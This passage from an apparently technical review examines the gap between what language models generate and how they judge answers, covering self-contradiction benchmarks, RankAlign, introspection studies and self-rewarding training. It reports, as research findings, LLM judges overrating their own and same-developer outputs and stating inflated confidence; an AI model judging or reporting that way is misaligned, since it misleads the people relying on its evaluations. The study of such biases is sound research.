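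West, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, proposed a gap in the other direction. They hypothesized that when a model and a person produce equally good work, the person is clearly better at understanding such work. They compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with crowdworkers on 13 language datasets. On ten, at least one model was better than people at writing answers but worse at picking the right answer from a list, and on seven, both models were. When the errors in the wrong options were subtle, GPT-4's accuracy at picking the right news summary fell from 100% to 19%, while people remained accurate.

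The paradox compares models with people, so it doesn't mean that models generate better than they judge. In the image tests, models were less accurate at generation than at selection, although people were more accurate than models at selection. West and colleagues also asked models questions about text that models had written. GPT-4 wrote a story in which friends spend years sketching designs for a house, then answered that the friends had sketched only one design. The researchers assumed that people would answer such questions about their own writing almost perfectly, but didn't test this.

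Li and colleagues built a benchmark that measures how often a model contradicts itself. In three of its six tasks, the model writes either a correct or a deliberately incorrect answer and later has to say which it was. In the other three, it has to pick the right option from two in random order. Guessing scores 50% in both designs, whereas a model that was only asked whether its answer is right could score 100% by always saying yes. The table gives the percentage of consistent pairs.

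| Task | What the model writes | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | text-davinci-003 | Alpaca 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | A right or wrong result | 67.7 | 75.6 | 84.4 | 53.9 |
| Plan arithmetic | An equation with one number changed to hit or miss a target | 66.0 | 62.0 | 60.0 | 50.2 |
| Prompt prioritisation | Text that fits a persona despite a conflicting task | 79.6 | 52.0 | 68.0 | 49.0 |
| Question answering | A right answer and a misleading one | 89.6 | 95.3 | 86.9 | 79.9 |
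| Style transfer | A rewrite in a given style, such as humorous | 92.6 | 94.3 | 85.7 | 74.6 |
| Harmful questions | A harmless or harmful reply | – | – | – | 51.6 |
| Average | | 79.1 | 75.8 | 77.0 | 59.9 |

A low score can come from poor generation even when the model judges correctly. In one of their examples, the model has to change one number in 4 × 19 + 3 × 11 so that the result is 52. It writes 4 × 7 + 3 × 11, which makes 61, and then correctly judges that this doesn't equal 52. The pair counts as inconsistent because the model failed to write what it was asked for.

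Li and colleagues then kept only the consistent pairs and trained Alpaca 30B on them, without using labels for the correct answers. The model's consistency rose from 60% to 93%, and both its answers and its verdicts became more accurate. So on these tasks, consistency was some evidence that a model was right.

### Contradictions in later models

All of these models are now far out of date, but their successors still contradict themselves. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) asked models to write an example of a concept, such as a slant rhyme, or a non-example. It then asked the same model, in a separate query, whether the text was an example. The scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.64, where 0 means no contradictions and 1 means as many as random answers would produce.

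Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, ran 12 tests of this kind on ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Their scale runs the other way, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The models averaged 0.89 when they wrote a valid example of a concept and later checked it. When GPT-5.2 had to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, and then solve its own question, it scored 0.13, with a standard error of 0.16, which is not distinguishable from chance.

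The more consistent models also repeated more of the medical mistakes in a collection that doctors had checked, even after adjusting for medical knowledge. This link is tentative because it rests on only ten models, and it weakened considerably when Mancoridis and Hitzig left out one test, on right answers with incomplete reasoning. Within a single model, consistency on a concept didn't predict mistakes on that concept. Still, the result is a reason not to treat consistency as a sign of reliability.

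Davidson and colleagues studied how the gap arises in training. They taught eight open models invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and tested them after each pass through the training text. The models learned to verify a fact before they could produce it, though with enough training production usually caught up. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, production of the earlier facts collapsed, while verification declined more slowly and stayed higher. When they replaced an answer with a new one, without any training text that denied the old one, the models produced only the new answer but accepted both as correct.

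GPT 5.4 and the Gemini 3 models show similar patterns on real facts. The gap is widest for facts with some web coverage but not much, and more reasoning didn't close it. Accepting two incompatible answers also matters for preference pairs, because separate yes-or-no verdicts may fail to rank two responses. If someone asked GPT 5.4 separately about the right score and a wrong score for an old basketball game, it would accept both about 10% of the time and neither about 18%, assuming its errors are independent.

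### RankAlign: comparing scores over many candidates

Li and colleagues test only answers that the model itself wrote, and they reduce every verdict to yes or no. *RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter standard, under which a model's confidence in an answer as a generator should correlate with its confidence in that answer as a judge. This standard also covers answers the model is unlikely to generate, because models often judge text that they would be unlikely to write.

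They give each candidate answer two scores. The generator's score is the log-odds of the candidate's first token, where $p_G$ is that token's probability after the question:

$$l_G = \log\frac{p_G}{1-p_G}.$$

The validator's score comes from the same model with a different prompt, which asks whether the candidate is correct:

$$l_V = \log\frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{No})}.$$

The gap is large when the Pearson correlation between these scores, taken over all questions and candidates, is low. For example, Gemma 2 2B answers yes when asked whether a poodle is a mammal, but the probability it gives "mammal" as a continuation of "A poodle is a kind of" ranks only 554th among the test examples. Conversely, "fruit" is its likeliest next token after "Olives are a kind of", but it answers no when asked whether olives are fruit.

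An overall correlation can be high just because both scores separate right answers from wrong ones, so Rodriguez and colleagues also calculate it within each group. When Gemma 2 2B had to match things to categories, the correlation was 0.76 overall, but 0.55 among right answers and 0.45 among wrong ones.

Their training method, RankAlign, works on two question-answer pairs at a time. It picks pairs whose generator log probabilities differ by at least a set amount. Write $v_w$ for the validator prompt about the answer the generator finds likelier, and $v_l$ for the prompt about the other answer. The loss is

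$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[\log\pi_\theta(\text{Yes}\mid v_w) - \log\pi_\theta(\text{Yes}\mid v_l)\big]\Big).$$

The loss resembles DPO's, but it compares one response, "Yes", after two prompts instead of two responses after one prompt, and it has no reference model. The generator's probabilities only set the target order, so training moves the model's judgments towards its likelihoods.

Suppose the model assigns "Yes" a probability of 0.2 when asked whether olives are fruit and 0.9 when asked whether poodles are mammals. The generator ranks the olive answer higher, so with $\beta = 1$ the loss is about 1.70. Training can reduce the loss by raising the olive probability, which is an improvement, but it can also do so by lowering the poodle probability, even though poodles are mammals.

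The table shows results for Gemma 2 2B. For the first two tasks, judging accuracy is the chance that a right candidate gets a higher validator score than a wrong one. The other two tasks contain only right answers, so judging accuracy is the share of answers the model accepts, and the correlation covers only right answers. For generating accuracy, a candidate counts as endorsed if its first token is among the generator's 100 most likely tokens.

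| Task | Correlation | Judging accuracy | Generating accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categories (poodle, mammal) | 0.76 → 0.94 | 97.0 → 93.5% | 83.7 → 83.8% |
| Synonyms in context | 0.58 → 0.77 | 86.1 → 87.0% | 77.7 → 51.1% |
| Last word of a passage | 0.06 → 0.60 | 90.8 → 67.7% | 99.3 → 94.8% |
| Trivia questions | 0.19 → 0.57 | 63.7 → 39.8% | 88.6 → 44.5% |

Across all models and tasks, the correlation rose by 0.318 on average. It also rose for words that hadn't appeared in training (from 0.76 to 0.93 on categories) and for prompts with different wording. Transfer to other tasks was uneven; for example, training Gemma on trivia lowered its correlation on categories by 0.20.

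As Gemma's agreement with itself increased, the share of right answers it accepted on trivia questions fell from 64% to 40%, and its accuracy at generating answers halved. Rodriguez and colleagues report that the two Llama models they tested lost little generating accuracy on the trivia and last-word tasks.

Rodriguez and colleagues also tried the reverse, training the generator to follow the validator. This raised the correlation less on categories, to 0.87, and lowered it on synonyms, from 0.58 to 0.47. But it improved the generator's accuracy on categories from 83.7% to 90.2%. They suspect that the validator's scores contain too little information to reshape the generator's distribution. The better direction depends on whether the generator or the validator is more accurate to begin with.

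### Ranking accuracy and the gap compared

Ranking accuracy and RankAlign's correlation both score given candidates by the generator's probabilities. Ranking accuracy compares these scores with human labels, and RankAlign's correlation compares them with the model's own verdicts.

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben-David and colleagues, 2025) measures likelihood ranking and judgement on the same scale. It defines a model's knowledge of a fact as the share of all pairs of right and plausible wrong answers in which the right answer scores higher. This share is the model's ranking accuracy if the score is the answer's likelihood, and the accuracy of its judgement if the score is the probability of "Yes" to a validator prompt.

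If a model's likelihoods order a share $g$ of the pairs correctly and its verdicts order a share $v$ correctly, the two orderings must disagree on at least $|v-g|$ of the pairs. For example, if a model has a ranking accuracy of 50% but judges 90% of pairs correctly, its likelihoods and verdicts disagree on at least 40% of them. If it also judges 50% correctly, they could agree on every pair.

In the following example, two models are asked for a planet without moons. They have identical generator probabilities but give different verdicts.

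| Candidate | Human label | Generator probability (both models) | Model A says "Yes" | Model B says "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mars | Wrong | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Mercury | Right | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Pluto | Wrong | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Venus | Right | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.90 |

The generator orders only one of the four pairs of right and wrong answers correctly, Mercury and Pluto, so both models have a ranking accuracy of 25%. In model A, the correlation between the two log-odds is above 0.99, so it has practically no generator-validator gap, but it is consistently wrong. In model B, the correlation is −0.33, although its verdicts order all four pairs correctly.

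RankAlign would push model B's verdicts towards model A's. The correlation would rise and the ranking accuracy would stay at 25%, but model B's judgement would get worse. Training the generator to follow the validator would correct model B's likelihood ordering but leave model A's unchanged. Low ranking accuracy therefore indicates a generator-validator gap only if the model's own verdicts agree with the human labels.

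Part of the measured gap isn't a contradiction. In *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), three of the RankAlign researchers revise their earlier standard. When someone asks for a noble gas, a good validator accepts both helium and oganesson, but a good generator names helium far more often.

They derive what a consistent agent's scores should look like. The agent is unsure which answers are valid, and it writes only answers that it takes to be valid. Its probability of writing $y$ is then its belief that $y$ is valid, $p_V$, times its average chance of choosing $y$ when $y$ is valid. Now ask it for an incorrect answer. Its probability of writing $y$, called $p_{G'}$, is $1 - p_V$ times its average chance of choosing $y$ when $y$ is invalid. Dividing one by the other gives

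$$\frac{p_V}{1-p_V} = \frac{p_G}{p_{G'}}\cdot r,$$

where $r$ is the ratio of the two average chances of choosing $y$, with the one for invalid answers on top. If common words are equally common in both roles, $r$ is 1 and frequency cancels out. Suppose the agent is 99% sure of both helium and oganesson, and chooses helium with probability 0.5 and oganesson with probability 0.001 in either role. The generator probabilities are 0.495 and 0.00099, a factor of 500 apart. The probabilities as incorrect answers are 0.005 and 0.00001, so $p_G/p_{G'}$ is 99 for both gases. Nobody can measure $r$ in a real model, however, and language models aren't consistent agents of this kind.

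The researchers tested two corrections on untrained models. One divides a response's probability by its probability when the prompt asks for an incorrect response. The other divides by its probability without a prompt, which is close to Holtzman and colleagues' correction for multiple-choice questions. Each cell gives the ranking accuracy over all pairs of right and wrong responses to the same prompt, then the correlation with the model's verdicts.

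| Task | Raw likelihood | Divided by probability without a prompt | Divided by probability as an incorrect response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 57.5% / 0.16 | 81.0% / 0.44 | 64.5% / 0.25 |
| Python code (HumanEval) | 65.7% / 0.34 | 72.9% / 0.22 | 71.1% / 0.39 |
| Members of a category | 66.9% / 0.32 | 77.7% / 0.50 | 81.2% / 0.48 |

The improvement on IFEval is striking because the responses are full-length and come from other sources, much like those in ordinary preference data. One prompt asks for an email with at least ten placeholders in square brackets. Gemma 2 9B's raw likelihoods ordered 43% of the pairs correctly, partly because short, generic emails that ignored the instruction were very likely. Dividing each response's likelihood by its probability without a prompt raised this to 85%, and the correlation with the model's verdicts rose from −0.24 to 0.64.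 On this prompt, much of the misordering and of the disagreement with the model's verdicts came from factors other than quality that affect likelihood.

The two measures don't always move together in practice either. On Python code, dividing by the probability without a prompt raised ranking accuracy by seven points but lowered the correlation from 0.34 to 0.22, although the paper describes both corrections as improving both measures on every task.

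Rodriguez and colleagues then trained generators so that ranking responses by corrected likelihood would match the generators' own verdicts, and added labelled examples to the training. For Gemma 4 31B on Python code, ranking accuracy rose from 72.9% to 94.2% and the correlation from 0.22 to 0.76. Fine-tuning on the labelled examples alone reached 84.5%, so a good part of the gain came from the labels. They didn't show that the model's generated answers improved.

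### Whether better judges are better generators

Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025), in *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, compared judging and generating across models. They ranked 15 models in both roles, with GPT-4o as the standard. For generation, GPT-4o compared each model's responses with those of an older GPT-4. For judging, they measured how well each model's choices between two responses agreed with GPT-4o's.

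The two rankings were nearly the same on Arena-Hard's technical prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.97, compared with 0.84 on AlpacaEval's more open-ended prompts. These figures exclude comparisons in which GPT-4o's preference changed when the responses swapped places, which made up 51% of cases on Arena-Hard and 58% on AlpacaEval. With those cases included, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.74. Correlations were also generally lower when a weaker model replaced GPT-4o as the standard.

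Models can rank in the same order as generators and as judges even if each one often contradicts itself. Suppose three models write good answers to 40, 60 and 80% of prompts and misjudge 35, 25 and 15% of their own answers, respectively. The rankings match perfectly, yet even the best model misjudges about one in seven of its own answers. A rank correlation across models depends only on their order in each role, so it would stay the same if every model became equally worse at judging.

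General capability probably explains much of the match, since the models ranged from small open ones to much stronger systems. Results from a larger group of 23 models also support this explanation. Judging ability had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.89 with human votes on the models' responses in Chatbot Arena, a public ranking. IFEval had a higher correlation, 0.92, even though it doesn't test judgement and instead uses simple programs to check whether responses follow instructions.

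Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UQ*, compared how fast models improve at answering questions and at judging answers. They wanted models to screen answers to unsolved questions, and tested the idea on 500 questions with known answers from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard benchmark. From o3-mini to o4-mini to o3, accuracy at judging other models' answers rose faster than accuracy at answering. The last model, o3, answered 20% of the questions correctly but judged 65% of answers correctly.

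The 65% is lower than the 80% that rejecting every answer would score when four out of five are wrong. In another test on 500 answers, the reported recall figures imply that only 65 were right, so rejecting them all would score 87%. The table separates the two kinds of success, using the precision and recall that Nie and colleagues report.

| Judge | Accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Average of the last two |
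|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, simple prompt | 22% | 91% | 11% | 51% |
| o3-mini, simple prompt | 24% | 97% | 13% | 55% |
| o3, simple prompt | 58% | 78% | 55% | 67% |
| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, repeated checks | 85% | 25% | 94% | 60% |

A judge that rejected everything would score 50% in the last column. By that measure, o3 is a better judge than o3-mini by 12 points, much less than the 34-point gap in accuracy. The claim that judging improves faster than answering is therefore weaker than it looks. The most elaborate procedure has the highest accuracy largely because it rejects nearly everything. It is still useful for sparing human reviewers, because 40% of the answers it accepts are right, compared with 21% for o3 with a simple prompt.

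Better generators weren't always better judges. o3 answered fewer questions correctly than Gemini 2.5 Pro but judged answers more accurately. Such reversals are easier to find among a few models of similar strength than among 15 models of widely different strength. With simple prompts, the judges overrated their own answers and those of other models from the same developer.

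## Do a model's judgements report its own likelihoods?

A model's judgement that one response is better than another might be based on its probability of generating each response, or on something else it has learned, such as what kinds of answer people praise. In the first case, asking the model which response is better would be an easy substitute for measuring likelihoods.

Most experiments on this question use grammar instead of preference pairs. A grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one can differ in a single word, which removes most of the differences in length, topic and style that distort likelihoods.

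### Measuring and asking

Direct measurement compares "The keys to the cabinet are on the desk" with "The keys to the cabinet is on the desk" by subtracting the second sentence's log-likelihood from the first's. Suppose a model gives "are" a probability of 0.30 and "is" 0.05 after "The keys to the cabinet", and the remaining words are equally likely in both sentences. The difference is then log 6, or about 1.8 nats in favour of the grammatical sentence.

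To get the model's judgement, a researcher puts both sentences in a prompt, numbered 1 and 2, asks which is the better English sentence, and compares the probabilities of "1" and "2" as the next token. Models may favour one number regardless of the sentences, so the researcher asks again with the order swapped and averages the two log-ratios. Suppose the grammatical sentence's number has a probability of 0.70 against 0.30 when that sentence comes first, and 0.45 against 0.55 when it comes second. The log-ratios are 0.85 and −0.20, and their average is 0.32 nats in favour of the grammatical sentence.

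The two methods agree here, but they use predictions made after different prompts. The model does have information about likelihood available when it answers, because it computes a prediction at every position in the prompt, including the one before "are". *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) found that a linear regression could recover a good deal of a text's length-normalised log-likelihood from the model's hidden states. This doesn't establish whether the model uses that information to answer.

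Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared measuring a model's probabilities directly with asking the model questions. They tested three Flan-T5 models and three versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on four tasks: predicting the last word of a sentence, choosing between two last words ("arrow" or "interview" after "The archer released the"), judging single sentences, and comparing two sentences. They worded the question for each task in three ways.

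Measuring likelihoods directly nearly always gave the best scores. The model's answers agreed less with its likelihoods as the task or the wording moved further from plain next-word prediction. Hu and Levy conclude that a wrong answer to a grammar question doesn't prove that a model lacks the grammatical knowledge, since the model may have that knowledge but fail to report it.

### Comparing a model with its near twins

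A model's answers and likelihoods can agree just because both are right. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, therefore use a stricter test. They measure how strongly a model prefers one sentence in a pair when asked, and correlate this across many pairs with the difference between the two sentences' log-likelihoods. They do this with the model's own likelihoods and with another model's. If the answers draw on the model's own likelihoods, they should correlate more strongly with those than with the other model's, even when the two models are almost identical.

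They tested 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. The most similar models they compared were versions of OLMo 2 trained on the same data in a different order. The grammar test had 1,048 sentence pairs, and the main analysis used the 294 on which at least 5% of the models disagreed. They worded the question in eight ways, including "Which sentence are you, as a large language model, more likely to produce?"

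All the models scored above chance with both methods. Those with fewer than 70 billion parameters did better by likelihood, and the larger ones did better when asked. But the two methods often got different pairs right. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only about 0.25. If each method picks the grammatical sentence 80% of the time, they would agree on 68% of pairs if their errors were independent, and on 76% with a kappa of 0.25.

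In a second experiment, Song and colleagues asked models which of two words was the better ending for a text. In one text, for example, Van Gogh declares his love to a woman and proposes either "marriage" or "fielder". Besides real sentences, they used nonsense sentences and random strings of words. These have no right answer, so the two methods couldn't agree just because both had found it.

The table gives the results for the OLMo models. The middle column is the average correlation between one model's answers and a different OLMo model's likelihoods. The last column shows how much that average changes when each model's answers are compared with its own likelihoods instead.

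| Test items | Correlation with another OLMo model's likelihoods | Change with the model's own |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar, disputed pairs | 0.145 | −0.011 |
| Grammar, all pairs | 0.362 | +0.001 |
| Wikipedia sentences | 0.354 | +0.007 |
| News sentences | 0.395 | +0.003 |
| Nonsense sentences | 0.155 | +0.006 |
| Random words | 0.180 | +0.008 |

None of the changes is statistically significant. Across all 21 models, a model's answers matched another model's likelihoods better when the two models were more alike, and they matched its own likelihoods no better than that similarity would predict. This was also true among the models with at least 70 billion parameters, though none of those had a twin.

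The result rules out the possibility that a model's answers simply report its likelihoods, since the two would then correlate far more strongly. It is weaker evidence against a partial influence. Suppose a model's answers correlate at 0.36 with its own likelihoods, and these correlate at 0.95 with its twin's. Even if the answers had no other link to the twin, they would correlate with the twin's likelihoods at about 0.34. The more similar the twins' likelihoods are, the less closely a model's answers can track its own likelihoods than its twin's. Song and colleagues acknowledge that theirs is a null result and that other models might behave differently.

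The newest comparison suggests that answers can also contain information that likelihoods obscure. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (Pasternak, 2026) tested 17 models from the Gemma 4, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families on emphasis. After the question "Who did Phil give a book to?", "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is a natural reply and "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is odd. Every model's likelihoods favoured the right emphasis more often than chance. In small models, likelihoods were more accurate than answers. But when asked to compare the sentences, Gemma 4 31B chose correctly 95.3% of the time, well above its score by likelihood.

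Pasternak's explanation is that models rarely write capitals or bold type unprompted, so both sentences are improbable and their likelihoods are a noisy guide. Their improbability matters less when they are in the prompt. To test this, Pasternak marked emphasis with random strings of punctuation, which are even less probable. Accuracy fell with both methods, but it fell more with likelihoods, after allowing for their often higher starting accuracy. Comparison significantly beat likelihood in twelve of the 34 combinations of model and prompt, up from five.

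Off-policy responses are also text a model would seldom write, so this may help explain why models judge preference pairs better than they order them by likelihood. Pasternak suggests that likelihoods test something like production, while prompts test something like comprehension. If so, the two measurements can disagree without either having failed.

### Models that predict their own behaviour

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, found evidence that models can access their own tendencies. They asked models about hypothetical outputs, such as the second character of their reply to a given prompt. Before any special training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. The researchers then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on new kinds of prompt. They also trained other models on the same examples.

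Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a stronger model, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4% of the time, compared with 36.6% for Llama predicting GPT-4o's. More training examples didn't close the gap.

Another of their tests bears more directly on likelihoods. If a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, it should predict "a" as the second character of its answer with probability 0.7. On a test of this kind, training Llama to predict itself reduced its average error from 23.0 to 8.7 percentage points, while training it on another model's behaviour reduced the error only to 21.3. The training examples showed only the most likely output, not its probability, so the model must have got the probabilities from somewhere else.

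Binder and colleagues suggest that a model answers such questions by simulating its reply internally and then identifying the property in question. The model would then be using its own likelihoods, at least for short outputs. This would also explain why the models couldn't predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, or the name of a story's main character. Responses in a typical preference pair are about as long as those reviews and stories.

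Song and colleagues reply that the ability appeared only after fine-tuning, so it is weak evidence about ordinary models asked to judge a response. They also point out that Llama and GPT-4o differ in many ways, and that a model may not need special access to itself to predict its own behaviour better than a very different model can. However, Binder and colleagues found that each model predicted itself better than the other did. They also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on replies from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Without any new training in self-prediction, its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

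Later results are mixed. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict how their answers would change if the prompt changed, and neither model predicted its own changes better than the other model did. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) found that, without any fine-tuning, models predicted themselves better than other models did when results were averaged over all the tasks (p = 0.021). The tasks included predicting a particular word among the first ten of a reply without writing the reply out. But the other models were not near-copies of the ones they predicted, so Song and colleagues' objection about similarity applies here too.

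*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) also reports that a model's explanations of its own answers helped outsiders predict its behaviour better than explanations by models from other families did. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), however, models' predictions of their own behaviour correlated with their actual behaviour at only 0.24, even when they saw the exact test questions. Given a record of a model's past behaviour, an outside model predicted that model's behaviour better than the model itself did (0.28 against 0.19).

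In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) had four GPT and Gemini models write a sentence and say whether their sampling temperature was high or low. High temperatures produce more improbable tokens, so a model that could compare its text with its own likelihoods might be able to identify the temperature. Instead, the models nearly always answered "high" when asked for a crazy sentence and "low" when asked for a factual one. They were no more accurate about their own sentences than about those of other models, and no better than chance in either case.

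In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) say that a model introspects in the strong sense only if it forms a representation of its own internal state, beyond merely using that state. They accept that Binder and colleagues' models may have simulated themselves, but don't count this as strong introspection. Simulation would be enough for a model's judgements to report its likelihoods, but nobody has shown that models simulate themselves when they judge full-length responses.

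### Confidence in an answer

Asking a model how sure it is of an answer raises the same problem. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had models propose an answer and then judge whether it was true. The probability of the reply "True", or P(True), was a fairly good guide to whether the answer was right. It was a better guide in larger models, and when the model first saw several of its own sampled answers. Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would know the answer. These predictions worked well on familiar tasks but were poorly calibrated on new ones.

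P(True) differs from an answer's likelihood because several correct answers to the same question can each have a P(True) near 1, while their likelihoods can't add up to more than 1. For example, a model asked who wrote *Middlemarch* can give a P(True) of 0.97 to both "George Eliot" and "Mary Ann Evans", Eliot's real name.

Good self-evaluation doesn't require special access either. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) trained classifiers to predict from a model's internal states whether its answer would be correct. Classifiers that used a strong outside model's internal states did about as well, presumably because many questions are hard for all models.

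When a model writes out its confidence, such as "90%" or "very likely", this adds another step between its likelihoods and its reported judgement. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) summarises earlier work that found stated confidence less reliable than confidence calculated from token probabilities, and more often too high. In one of the studies it describes, stated scores were close to the maximum for both right and wrong answers.

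Part of the problem may be what models mean by probability words. Petridis and colleagues asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to turn eleven probability expressions into numbers. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do, but on average took "possible" to mean about 51%, compared with 37% for people. The researchers also gave models a number, asked for a matching expression, and then asked what number that expression meant. Most models gave roughly the original number, but a few matched it no better than chance.

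A model's written verdict can differ from the verdict its first-token probabilities suggest. Suppose a prompt asks which of two sentences is better, "1" or "2", and the model's first token is "Sentence" with probability 0.96, "1" with 0.03 and "2" with 0.01. Comparing the probabilities of "1" and "2" suggests that the model prefers sentence 1. But if "Sentence" is usually followed by "2", the model will nearly always write that sentence 2 is better. Wang and colleagues reported such mismatches in instruction-tuned models in 2024. To avoid them, Song and colleagues ended their prompts with "My answer is", so that a number was the natural next token. The problem is worse when a model reasons before its verdict, because its first tokens are part of the reasoning.

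### When judgements favour likely text

A model's judgements could be partly influenced by likelihood even if it judges pairs far more accurately than its likelihoods rank them. The main reason to suspect this is that language-model judges tend to rate their own outputs higher than other models' outputs, which is called self-preference.

A model usually assigns higher probability to its own text than to text from elsewhere, so its own text has lower perplexity (the reciprocal of length-normalised likelihood). Judges may therefore favour their own text because of its low perplexity. If so, they should also favour other writers' text when it is equally probable, and should not favour their own text when it is less probable.

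The same bias can have other causes. The model's answers may really be better, or the same training may have led it both to write long answers and to rate them highly. A mistaken belief also leads a model to write a wrong answer and then accept it, without comparing probabilities. According to *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026), earlier studies found that part of the bias disappears after controlling for the quality of the answers and the judge.

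The same paper tested for self-preference in a task where answers could be checked against real results. Five models predicted how well research ideas would work, including ideas they had proposed. A model was only 0.01 standard deviations more optimistic about its own ideas than the other four models were about the same ideas (95% interval −0.06 to +0.08), after adjusting for each model's general optimism. Self-preference therefore isn't inevitable, though forecasting a measurable result depends less on taste than choosing between two essays does.

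The grammar experiments suggest a way to separate these explanations. If a judge's verdicts follow its own likelihoods more closely than those of a very similar model, the text's familiarity to that particular judge plays a part. If they follow both equally, the bias more likely comes from something the two models share, such as their training data.

### Training a model on its own verdicts

In self-rewarding training, a model writes several responses to a prompt, then scores them when given a second prompt. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses form a preference pair. Developers train the model on such pairs with a method like DPO, then repeat the process with the new model. Chen and colleagues warn that when models judge responses or improve themselves, "poor ranking accuracies can induce strong negative feedback loops".

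They give no experiment to support the warning. It also doesn't follow directly from their results, because self-rewarding training takes its labels from prompted verdicts, which can be right where the likelihood ordering is wrong. The warning applies much better to methods that use likelihood or confidence itself as the reward.

A simple calculation shows when prompted verdicts could cause the same trouble. Suppose a model writes either a good or a poor response, and let $\ell$ be the log of the odds that it writes the good one. Let the log-odds that it judges the good one better be $s + \lambda\ell$, where $s$ measures how well it recognises quality and $\lambda$ how far its verdicts lean towards responses it already finds likely. By the formula for the optimal model, perfect training on these verdicts, with the previous model as the reference, gives

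$$\ell_{\text{new}} = \ell + \frac{s + \lambda\ell}{\beta}.$$

The table gives the share of good responses over two rounds, with $\beta = 1$. At $s = 1.39$, a judge with no such leaning picks the good response 80% of the time.

| What the judge responds to | Start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only ($s = 1.39$, $\lambda = 0$) | 30% | 63% | 87% |
| Likelihood only ($s = 0$, $\lambda = 1$) | 30% | 16% | 3% |
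| Both ($s = 1.39$, $\lambda = 1$) | 30% | 42% | 68% |
| Both ($s = 1.39$, $\lambda = 1$) | 10% | 5% | 1% |

In the first row, the model starts with the wrong likelihood ordering and training corrects it, so poor ranking alone doesn't start a harmful loop. In the last row, the judge is just as sensitive to quality, but the poor response is so much likelier at the start that familiarity outweighs quality in its judgement. Whenever $s + \lambda\ell$ is negative, each round of training strengthens the error. $\beta$ affects the speed of the change but not its direction.

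The calculation treats $s$ and $\lambda$ as fixed. In practice the judge and the writer share weights, so training the writer can also improve or worsen the judge's ability to recognise quality. Real training also stops well short of the optimum, which slows the loop in either direction.

A model whose verdicts and writing share a bias from the same training data has a positive $\lambda$ even if it never uses its likelihoods to judge. The null result of Song and colleagues therefore doesn't rule out feedback in self-rewarding training. Developers could estimate the risk before training by having people compare some pairs of the model's own responses, then testing whether the model's verdicts still favour the likelier response in pairs that people consider equally good.

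## Values measured by likelihood, by generation and by stated judgement

Values are harder to test than grammar or facts because many questions about values have no agreed answer that could show which of two measures is right. When a model's likelihoods, generated text and stated judgements disagree, the disagreement may therefore come from the model or from how the researchers asked.

### From likelihood scores to written answers

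Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic used likelihoods to test whether language models had three values, helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). They wrote about 200 pairs of responses and counted how often a model gave the better response the higher probability, which is in effect a ranking accuracy.

Ranking a fixed set of options by log-probability made sense when models had only learned to predict text. These models followed instructions so poorly that their written answers were hard to interpret, as *Look at the Text* (2024) explains, and ranking avoided that problem.

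Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans used both methods in *TruthfulQA* (2021), a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. In one format, the model wrote an answer and people judged whether it was true. In the other, the researchers compared the likelihoods the model gave to true and false reference answers. The largest GPT-3 model's written answers were truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people. Larger models tended to do worse than smaller ones in both formats, but the formats could still have disagreed on individual questions.

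Instruction tuning made written answers usable and weakened the case for measuring models by likelihood. *Look at the Text* found that tuned models generally scored higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, when researchers used the written answer instead of the first token's probabilities. *My Answer is C* (Wang and colleagues, 2024) reported mismatches between first tokens and written answers on opinion questions from Pew surveys.

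### What a comparison has to hold constant

For a single prompt, likelihood and generation can't really disagree about what a model tends to do. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) defines the likelihood of an action $a$ in a scenario $x$ as a sum over all the texts $s$ that express it:

$$p_\theta(a \mid x) = \sum_{s \in C_a} p_\theta(s \mid x).$$

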